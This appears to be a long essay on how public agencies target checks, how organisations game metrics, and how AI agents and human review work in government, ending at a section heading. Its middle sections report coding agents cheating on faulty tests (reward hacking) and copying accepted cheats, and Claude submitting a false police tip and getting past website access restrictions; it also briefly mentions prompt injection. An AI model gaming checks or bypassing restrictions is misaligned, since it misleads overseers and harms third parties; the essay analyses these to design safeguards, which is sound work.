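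The better the targeting, the more an agency loses by checking at random instead. If targeted checks find a problem in 40% of cases and random ones in 5%, switching 100 checks from targeted to random means finding 35 fewer problems and putting 95 people, rather than 60, through a check that finds nothing. The agency has to decide how much it values what it learns from random checks. Random checks also provide some deterrence, because the tax office's clients would be less likely to pad small claims if a few of those claims still got checked.

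Greece used a more selective version of this idea at its borders in the summer of 2020. It could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19, so it used a system called Eva to choose them. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Nature published in 2021, describe how it worked:

1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving.
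2. Eva grouped travellers into types by country, region, age and gender, and estimated how common infection was in each type from recent tests.
3. It gave most priority to types with a high estimated infection rate, but also reserved some tests for types it knew little about.
4. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Eva's designers, explains the third step. If Eva had tested only the travellers with the highest estimated risk, within days it would have had no recent data on moderate-risk types of traveller, and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them. It therefore also ran exploratory tests, which targeted the types with the least certain estimates rather than travellers chosen purely at random.

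Bastani and colleagues estimate that during August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In October, when fewer people were travelling and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio fell to 1.36. During the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as policies based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive test rates would have.

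Greece didn't run the alternatives side by side, so the designers estimated their results by reweighting Eva's own tests. The comparisons cover the whole system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the exploratory tests. Still, the published statistics were a poor substitute for testing, since models that used them to identify high-risk countries did barely better than guessing.

Officials kept control of a more sensitive decision, whether to require everyone coming from a particular country to test negative before travelling. Eva's estimates helped them decide, but they didn't want to commit to a fixed cut-off. Requiring a test also changed who arrived. Non-essential travel from an affected country fell by about 39%, and infection became less common among those who still came, so Eva's earlier results for that country were no longer a good guide.

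### Targets in the English health service

Organisations that know which numbers their superiors are watching can do more than change their behaviour. They can also change the numbers.

From 2001 to 2005 the government gave English health service organisations, or "trusts", public ratings of zero to three stars. It began with acute hospitals, added ambulance services in 2002 and covered every type of trust from 2003. A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, counted most. Managers whose trusts got no stars could lose their jobs. According to Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, the share of patients who spent over four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. They also collected evidence of how some trusts met their targets:

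- A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Hospitals had to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, so some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an undercount.

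In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of the organisations had gamed their figures. Nobody systematically audited the data, so the true extent is unknown. In 2004–05 trusts reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

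The strongest evidence that targets worked comes from ambulance services. All four countries of the United Kingdom set a target of reaching 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but only England publicly ranked its trusts on it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that the number of English trusts meeting the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. The other three countries missed it by wide margins, and Wales responded by lowering its target to 65% and then to 60%.

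Falsified times probably don't explain the whole rise. If a third of the 31 trusts had only appeared to meet the target, about 16 would still have met it, compared with 3 at the start. This is a rough calculation, because trusts also had some freedom over which calls to treat as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls they treated this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

The improvement didn't spread to calls that mattered less for the ratings. Less urgent emergencies had no eight-minute target, and only one trust reached 75% of them within eight minutes, both at the beginning and at the end of the period. These calls had a longer limit that carried little weight in the ratings, and the number of trusts meeting it fell from 18 to 11 between 2001–02 and 2003–04.

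Hospital waiting times show a similar contrast between countries. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. But England had also increased health spending sharply. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a study of health policy, reports that hospitals treated few extra patients. They cut the longest waits by treating long-waiting patients ahead of others with more urgent needs.

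Bevan and Hamblin accept that public rankings encourage gaming. They argue that if nobody has a reason to game a system, managers probably don't take it seriously enough to improve, so governments should plan defences against gaming from the start. The ambulance results support the first part of this argument. The case of the eye patients shows what can happen when governments add the defences later.

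### Moving money between categories

Governments also control departments by setting limits and minimum levels for particular kinds of spending. A department can comply by changing what it spends or by reclassifying the spending. Hood and Piotrowska document such reclassification in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, drawing on official papers and more than 100 interviews.

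Their largest example is the Private Finance Initiative, under which private companies borrowed the money to build schools and hospitals, and public bodies paid them back over 25 to 30 years. The government owed the payments, but much of this debt didn't appear in its official total. As late as 2016–17, the main measure of debt left out up to £33 billion.

In the early 2000s, new accounting rules gave departments separate budgets for cash and for costs such as the declining value of equipment. In 2003 the defence ministry planned to move £1 billion a year from the second budget to the first for three years. The Treasury concluded that 35% of the supposed savings came from accounting changes made to enable these transfers.

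Governments can meet a minimum spending target by widening the definition of what counts. Britain had promised to spend 2% of its national income on defence, and in 2015 it began counting war pensions and some contributions to United Nations peacekeeping towards this total. It also classified more of other departments' spending as overseas aid, which helped it meet a target of 0.7%.

None of this was clearly illegal, and some of it had other justifications. Supporters of private finance, for example, argued that it reduced delays and cost overruns. Hood and Piotrowska chose cases that show how the gaming works, so their study can't show how common it is. The damage to control is easier to see, because if the definition of defence spending changes, Parliament can't tell from the total whether the country is spending more on defence. Officials can respond by adding new categories, but each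 new boundary creates another opportunity to move money across it.

An optimiser that allocates a budget could also improve its measured results by redefining the categories, if it were able to choose them. An agency can prevent this by fixing the definitions before the search begins and recalculating the figures for earlier years whenever a definition changes.

### A surge of AI-written submissions

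Many public services have relied on the effort of applying to keep demand down. Britain's benefits ministry, for instance, bases its budgets on past claim rates among eligible people. AI systems that explain the rules and write the letters make these rates less reliable, in much the way Lucas described, even if the government hasn't changed its policy.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges in the number or complexity of requests that strained a service and that someone had attributed to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they received were over 4,000 pages long. In 87% of the 84 cases, people used AI to produce text with little effort but still handled the rest of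 the process themselves.

Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if AI could plausibly make applying easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and someone had publicly linked the two. Government officials made that link in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Any of these sources could be wrong, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surges or how common such surges are. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The study could also have missed many cases, because a form with a few short fields looks much the same whether or not AI completed it.

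In 14 cases the government responded by making it harder to submit something. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered charging for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to contain most surges, mainly because similar measures worked in the past. Officials can introduce them quickly, but a fee deters people who are short of money more than people with weak claims.

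For example, suppose a tax office normally gets 1,000 refund claims a month, of which 600 are valid. AI tools lead to another 1,000, of which 500 are valid. A fee that deters half of all claimants, regardless of merit, brings the workload back to 1,000 claims, but 550 people who were owed money no longer claim it. The office could refund the fee to successful claimants, although they would still need the money up front. Charging for appeals would do further damage, because appeals also help agencies find their own mistakes.

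Schmitz and colleagues recommend that agencies prepare before submissions surge. An agency that requires people to verify their identity can limit how many requests each person makes, without charging a fee. This wouldn't prevent a 4,000-page letter, but a structured form with short fields would. Redesigning a service can take years, and in some countries it isn't clear that an agency may lawfully refuse free-form submissions. In 21 cases, governments have instead started using AI tools themselves, for instance to sort public comments or detect fake medical certificates in disability benefit claims.

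## AI agents that carry out government tasks

Software that sorts public comments does one job and passes the results to an official. An AI agent could also look up who sent each comment, reply to the sender and update the file. The agent plans these steps itself, so officials' control depends on how the goal is worded and which actions the agent can take.

### Permissions in place of instructions

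Suppose a claim for rent support arrives without the payslip for March. Fixed-rule software follows the rule a programmer wrote for that situation, perhaps sending a standard letter and waiting 14 days, and stops if there is no rule. An agent with the goal "bring this claim to a decision within ten days" can ask the claimant for the payslip, ask the employer, estimate the claimant's pay from tax records, or close the claim as incomplete. The office has neither told the agent to take any of these steps nor ruled them out.

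AI agents, like caseworkers, often get vague instructions. Caseworkers fill the gaps with training, office habits and some idea of what would get them into trouble. An agent fills them with patterns from its own training, which the office didn't choose and can't easily inspect. An agent can also deal with a case that nobody foresaw, the kind fixed-rule software handles worst, so a claimant might get her money the same day instead of waiting for a letter.

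The office controls an agent mainly through *permissions*, which determine which tools it can use and on which records. Approving every possible sequence of actions in advance would be impractical. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has nearly 10 million possible sequences (5 to the power of 10), not counting differences in what it writes, such as the wording of a letter.

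The steps an agent takes also have effects. Boston's algorithm went through huge numbers of timetables without changing anyone's school day, because the timetables existed only inside the computer. But an agent that asks the employer has told the employer about the claim, even if it then tries something else.

The more steps a task has, the more likely an agent is to make an error. An agent that processes a claim in 20 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time will get the whole claim right only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent and no later step corrects them.

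### One claim, from goal to payment

Say rent support is €500 a month, minus 50 cents for every euro of monthly income above €1,200. The claimant usually earns €1,600, so she should get €300. In March she earned €1,900 because she worked overtime.

| Step | Effect outside the software | What an official could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An official gives the agent its goal | None | Reword the goal, or add a rule about missing papers |
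| 2. The agent reads the claim and drafts a plan | None | Read the plan, though the agent may depart from it |
| 3. It looks up her tax record | It has opened private data | Restrict access to this claimant and this year |
| 4. It emails the employer about March | The employer learns that she has claimed support | Require approval before any contact with outsiders |
| 5. It records €1,900 as her monthly income | Other offices may use the figure | Keep the entry as a draft |
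| 6. It calculates €150 and sends the decision | She gets €150 a month too little | Approve the decision before it goes out |
| 7. It closes the claim | The office counts a success | Check a sample of closed claims |

An official who checks the sum at step 6 will find it correct, because €500 minus half of €700 is €150. The mistake happened at step 5, and the official would have to go back to the payslips to find it. Approval at step 6 also comes too late to stop the email to the employer.

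One more sentence at step 1, such as "use the average of the last three months", would have prevented the wrong award. But somebody would have had to anticipate overtime, just as Dantzig would have had to anticipate vinegar. The rule about contacting outsiders is more robust because it works whatever the agent's reason for writing to them.

### Plans and systems in use

The United Arab Emirates has set itself an unusually ambitious target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agentic AI would transform half of government sectors, services and processes within two years. The cabinet approved a strategy in November, according to Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*. Its targets include:

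- training 80,000 federal employees in AI
- cutting the time it takes to complete government operations and develop strategies by at least 50%
- improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%
- running at least 90% of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure

The targets, as Gokulan reports them, have no baselines. If 95% of decisions are correct today, a 90% improvement in accuracy can only sensibly mean cutting errors from 5% to 0.5%, and officials would need to know today's error rate to tell whether they had done it. The headline target of half of services is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for how much people use each service. A department with 100 services could meet it by converting the 50 least used, which would hardly affect the public, while a department that converted one service handling most of its cases would report only 1%.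 British departments met spending targets by changing what counted, and "half of services" gives departments at least as much room to do that.

Most of what the Emirates had announced by late November was preparation. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Gokulan lists 17 technology partners that will give government bodies access to models and platforms. Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* describes nine companies that will support the training. Mira, an assistant for government services, becomes available in March 2027. Dubai's own programme "will assess" hundreds of cases across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator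 to transform public-facing government services* (2026). These announcements don't include the number of claims or permits that agents already handle.

Figures on AI in government can exaggerate how far agents have spread. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 member countries, but its report *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) counts AI of every kind. The OECD also warns that pilots with little potential to grow are multiplying.

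OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) provides better evidence on agents, based on interviews. The researchers contacted 74 organisations, and 25 agreed to talk, including developers, companies and government bodies; nine were Japanese. None said it had given agents unrestricted autonomy, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). They typically fixed the scope of the task and required a person's approval for irreversible steps, such as making payments or deleting data. Organisations that volunteer to discuss their controls are probably more careful than average, and the researchers measured nothing themselves.

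PyTorchKR lists several problems the organisations had not solved, including a shortage of tools for evaluating agents, unclear responsibility when several organisations are involved, and weaker performance in languages other than English. Another is *prompt injection*, in which text inside a document or web page acts as an instruction to the agent. This would be a concern for a benefits office, because it routinely reads documents sent in by the public.

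Officials from several governments have formed the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government to work on such problems. In September 2026 the group wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* that agents could bring real value to public services, but that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe, secure and trustworthy. This was the members' own opinion, not an official OECD position. They don't expect agents to develop the same way everywhere, because their countries have different laws, administrative traditions and technical skills.

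Some proposals give agents a great deal to do at once. The World Economic Forum (2026) suggests that governments think in terms of whole workflows that cut across ministries, such as eligibility assessment and fraud detection. Decisions of these kinds went wrong in Amsterdam, even though the software there could only recommend an investigation.

### Specification gaming among coding agents

*Specification gaming* means meeting the written objective or rule in a way that defeats its purpose. English hospitals did this when they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. An agent that must decide each claim within ten days could do it by rejecting every claim with a missing payslip.

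*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments on how this behaviour spreads. Reward hacking is a common name for specification gaming that exploits flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where each agent is roughly one working session of a model.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests to run on its code. One test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. Breaking the rule to pass that test counted as cheating.

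In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. These are results for the model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with nothing on record yet | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work on record | 4% |
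| In a team, with an accepted cheat on record | **94%** |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the jump to 94% is large, and Vaid found a similar pattern in other models.

A third of the agents cheated before they had seen any other agent do it. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents given an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out. A government office could easily include a similar sentence, because telling an agent how the office measures success looks like helpful background.

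Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat on the record still cheated. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. The first explanation fits the experiments in which Vaid changed only the label, since agents copied the same code more often when it was labelled as accepted. The second explains why so many of them copied rejected code. Both are probably true. If so, an office that keeps successful past cases on file for its agents should remove bad examples rather than only mark them.

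Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, a message from an honest teammate in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

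The effect of having an accepted cheat on record also depends on the model. Cheating rose from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study that Vaid cites, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results are not a reason to trust one company's models in general.

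### Unintended actions on real websites

Vaid's agents worked in private copies of each task, where cheating harmed nobody. In October 2026 Anthropic described cases in which Claude's actions reached real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, reaching data behind an access restriction, and exceeding the limits of the tool Claude used to read web pages.

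Anthropic itself judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

One agency, the Philadelphia police, identified itself as the recipient of a false tip from an AI model. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

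The false tip looks more like the missing payslip than like specification gaming, because the tip didn't help Claude pass anything. A tip form is a web page where a visitor can perform a task, so the instruction as reported would cover it unless something else excluded it.

In a second case, Anderson writes, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Properly built software can block submissions even when the agent doesn't follow an instruction to stop. However, two of Anthropic's four categories involve Claude getting past a technical restriction. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

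### How far the results carry over

An agency can't estimate how often its own agent will misbehave from a list of incidents or from a rate measured in programming tests. Each of Vaid's tasks was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most real work can be done honestly, so the number of failures depends on how often an agent meets a task that it can't complete within the rules.

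Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a month, and 200 can't honestly pass its computer checks, perhaps because the form requires a document some people don't have. If the agent forced through 7% of them, as lone agents did in Vaid's test, that would be 14 claims. At 94%, it would be 188. The benefits office's figure might fall inside or outside that range, but the calculation suggests that fixing the form would be a cheap first remedy.

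An agent that cheats in none of 84 independent trials could still have a true cheating rate as high as about 3.5%, or seven of the 200 claims. Vaid's trials were less informative than 84 independent trials would be, because most groups of 84 consisted of 14 problems attempted six times each.

An agency can get more relevant evidence by writing dummy claims that nobody could complete honestly and counting how many the agent reports. If it reports all of 300 varied claims, the agency can be fairly confident that the failure rate on claims of that kind is below 1%. The agent should see the same shared notes and past cases that it would see in real use, because Vaid's agents behaved very differently alone. It should also work in a copy of the office's systems that can't send anything out. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the model changes, and the supplier may decide the timing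 of those changes.

### What the safeguards cost

Governments have begun to write guidance on agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added a section on them to its technical standard for AI, as Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports. Singapore has a framework for businesses that covers limits on autonomy and when a person must approve an action, according to PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies*. Each safeguard takes up some of the time that agents are often used to save.

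The staff time needed for approval is the easiest to estimate. Suppose an office gets 400 claims a day and its agent takes 20 actions on each one. An official needs two minutes to check an action, six minutes to check a decision, or 30 minutes to handle a claim without the agent. Each official can spend six hours a day on this work.

| What officials do | Hours a day | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
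| Approve every action | 267 | 45 |
| Handle every claim themselves | 200 | 34 |
| Approve every decision | 40 | 7 |
| Approve only refusals and reductions (a quarter of decisions) | 10 | 2 |

On these figures, approving every action takes more work than not having an agent. *Human out of the loop*, an undated set of slides, makes the same point and adds that staff bypass such checks under pressure. It recommends letting routine actions run with a log, requiring approval for more important ones and blocking critical ones until someone has reviewed them. This is sensible, but somebody has to sort the actions first, and in the rent example an office might well have treated an email to an employer as routine. Approval also helps only if officials notice mistakes, and they often miss them.

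Government services may still be much faster with AI agents even if an official has to approve the agents' work. If a claim takes ten days now and the agent needs ten minutes, a claimant who waits overnight for an official's approval still gets an answer about ten times sooner than before. An office could meet the Emirates' target of halving the time with days to spare.

*Narrow permissions* create work for officials whenever the agent lacks a tool it needs. If an agent handling 400 claims a day can't contact employers, and one claim in ten requires it, officials have to make 40 enquiries a day themselves. At ten minutes each, that is nearly seven hours of work. Officials also need to consider permissions in combination. Reading tax records and writing letters are both reasonable permissions for processing claims, but an agent with both could put a claimant's tax details in a letter to the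 claimant's employer.

*Reversible actions* give people time to object. The office could hold each refusal or reduction for two days before it takes effect, and pay everyone else immediately. The delay would then seldom hurt claimants, although the office might struggle to recover money paid by mistake. Some actions can't be undone. For example, the office can't make the employer forget the email, and staff in the Dutch agencies sometimes couldn't delete a wrong decision even after withdrawing it.

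*Spending limits* can cause almost no disruption if they follow from the law. No monthly award in the example can exceed €500, so the software can refuse any larger payment and leave the occasional back payment to an official. A *rate limit* caps how many actions of one kind the agent can take in a given time. If the office normally refuses or reduces about 100 claims a day, a limit of 130 would almost never interrupt its work, but it would stop a faulty agent that began refusing everyone. If a new law properly raised the daily number of refusals and reductions to 200, 70 people a day would have to wait until someone changed the limit. The limit also wouldn't stop an agent that wrongly refused 20 extra people a day, which would affect 1,200 people over 60 working days.

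An agent needs a named owner mainly because someone has to look for such failures. Cressman's (2026) *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, a guide for American state and local agencies, has four principles: oversight and ownership, a clear purpose, fewer known risks and an accessible audit trail. Cressman admits that small teams may not manage everything, and asks them to write down what they left out and why.

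An agent's owner can check its work without slowing down individual claims. Reading the full logs of 20 random claims a week, at 15 minutes each, takes five hours and could reveal that the agent treats overtime as regular pay. But the owner needs those hours and the authority to pause the agent, and both are harder to arrange when a workflow crosses ministries. If the tax office controls the records, the housing ministry pays the rent support and a third body runs the agent, they should agree, before the agent starts work, who can switch it off.

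## Officials who review the system's output

In *human review*, a person checks an individual output before or after it takes effect. Many governments rely on it as their main safeguard when software helps to make decisions about citizens. But an official can check the rent-support agent's arithmetic, find it correct and still approve a payment of half what the claimant should get.

### What a reviewer has to do

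The official has to look at the claimant's earlier payslips to notice that the agent has used an unusually high month's pay. The official also has to find out that the difference was overtime, because €1,900 might be her new salary. Correcting the award then takes time and the authority to change the income figure. The official also has to leave correct decisions alone, and someone who reacts to this case by distrusting every rise in income will start overturning them.

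The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers that they may override the system, training them on cases with known errors, and showing them the system's confidence levels and limits. It also says that overriding the system shouldn't harm a reviewer's career, which is a risk where managers count how many cases each person completes.

An office can test its reviewers by adding decisions it knows to be wrong to their queue and counting how many they reject, as long as it intercepts any they approve before they go out. Without such a test, managers can't tell whether a reviewer agrees with the system because it is right or because the reviewer has stopped checking.

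Some agencies save time by asking staff to step in only for exceptions. Something then has to identify the exceptions, and the rent agent had no reason to treat this claim as unusual.

### How many mistakes get through

The rent office gets 400 claims a day, and needs seven officials to approve every decision at six minutes each. Suppose they catch 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reject 2% of the correct ones. In ten working days, the agent makes 4,000 decisions:

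| Share of the agent's decisions that are wrong | Errors without review | Errors that reviewers miss | Correct decisions that reviewers reject | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 160 | 72 | 232 |
| 5% | 200 | 80 | 76 | 156 |
| 1% | 40 | 16 | 79 | 95 |

If 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong, about 2,000 errors a year get past the reviewers, who also create nearly as many new ones. If only 1% are wrong, the office would make fewer errors without them. Review reduces the total only if:

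e × c > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct decisions that they reject. With these reviewers, review helps only if the agent is wrong more than 3.2% of the time.

The table gives equal weight to all errors, but they often aren't equally bad. If a mistaken rejection only sends the claim to a colleague for a second look, it delays the claim by a day, whereas a mistaken refusal could lead to someone losing their home. An office might then sensibly accept many false alarms to catch a few more wrong refusals.

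Giving reviewers less time per case can also change the result. If the office halved the time and reviewers caught only 30% of the 200 errors in the middle row, they would miss 140. Adding the 76 correct decisions they rejected gives 216 wrong decisions, more than the 200 there would be without review.

Britain's welfare department shows how long a thorough check can take. Its staff each completed an average of 1.07 benefit reviews per day in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). For each review, they collect documents and interview the claimant by telephone. At that pace, the rent office would need about 374 officials instead of seven. Most decisions don't need a check this thorough, but an official with six minutes can't find out much that isn't already in the file.

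### More kinds of error than responses

More reviewers wouldn't solve every problem, because an agent can also make more kinds of mistakes than its reviewers can recognise and correct. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the underlying limit in his 1956 introduction to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His *law of requisite variety* compares the number of different disturbances with the number of different responses available to whoever is trying to control the result:

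number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby's principle that "only variety can destroy variety" applies to officials who review decisions. Suppose the agent makes 12 kinds of mistakes, and a reviewer can only approve a decision, reject it or ask for another document. Even the best use of these three responses leaves at least four different outcomes, but the office wants only the correct award. To reach it every time, the reviewer would need 12 different responses and would have to be able to tell the 12 mistakes apart.

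Reviewers also need practice. An official who checks 60 decisions a day, of which 5% are wrong, sees three wrong ones a day. If there are 12 equally common kinds of mistake, each turns up about every four working days. If there are 60 kinds, each turns up about once a month, and the official will miss some of those mistakes and never find out.

The law holds only if the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. A reviewer can sometimes avoid this condition by sending a claim back to a caseworker, who redoes it from the beginning. This one response corrects a wrong income, a wrong address or a wrong number of children, but it takes 30 minutes, and the reviewer still has to notice that something is wrong.

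The office can also limit the mistakes the system can make. If an agent has no way to contact employers, it can't disclose too much to them, and nobody has to check its emails to them. Alternatively, each reviewer could specialise in one part of the decision, such as income or tenancy, and see the same mistakes more often, although each claim would then pass through several people.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

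Governments have mostly required human review without asking whether reviewers can do it. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. All of these are laws or proposed laws.
- Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, for instance to override a risk score.
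- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, to rule out token checks.

Green's main criticism is that evidence doesn't support any of these approaches. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with discretion often choose the wrong recommendations to override. The policies on meaningful input don't define it precisely, but suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree with risk scores, but this hasn't reliably improved their decisions. Studies Green cites also found that explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and that people over-rely on automated systems even when they have been trained and told to check them.

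Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, yet they ask the same staff to judge which predictions are wrong.

The other criticism, from Green, is that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty system, and then shifts the blame for its mistakes from the people who chose it to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

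The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on discretion in a similar way when it allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they can, their accuracy matters.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises the same concern about Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a public algorithm register. The register emphasises that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because staff may see the tool as neutral and their managers may encourage them to do so. It describes how review could fail but does not measure how often it does.

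### What people do with advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. It is a familiar problem in aircraft cockpits, but experiments suggest that people advised by an algorithm wrongly reject its advice at least as often as they accept it too readily.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but didn't seem more willing to accept correct advice. A rate of 9% can still be serious. If it is a share of all trials, and the advice was wrong in one trial out of five, the public followed nearly half of the wrong advice.

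Researchers in the Netherlands asked people to assess teachers and showed them a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. People were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. But in a second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers then repeated the experiment with civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful than usual.

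Professional experience can both help and hinder officials when they review a system's output. *‘Just like I thought’* studied how Dutch police officers responded to recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers could correct a system that contradicts what they know, but could also reject a fair recommendation that contradicts a prejudice. They are least likely to catch the mistakes they would have made themselves. This is a particular problem for systems like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which learned from the judgements of the city's own staff.

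The evidence on judges comes from real courts as well as laboratories. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges who saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial release decisions, followed them 70% of the time. It also cites an analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration. A reduction of that size would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But this evidence is weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

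Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In several American jurisdictions that Green reviews, judges often overrode recommendations to release a defendant and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

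Averages like these can hide large differences between individuals. A 2025 study cited in *Man and machine* found that some judges do better than the algorithm. A court that could identify these judges might let them override the algorithm more freely than their colleagues. Identifying them is hard because a court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

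A score can influence people even when they reject it. Green reports that in simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public who saw risk scores gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A record of how often officials override a system wouldn't show this influence.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight either uses artificial tasks or is theoretical. An agency therefore can't base its staffing plans on a catch rate from these experiments. The 60% in the rent office's table is invented, and few agencies could replace it with a measured figure.

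### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

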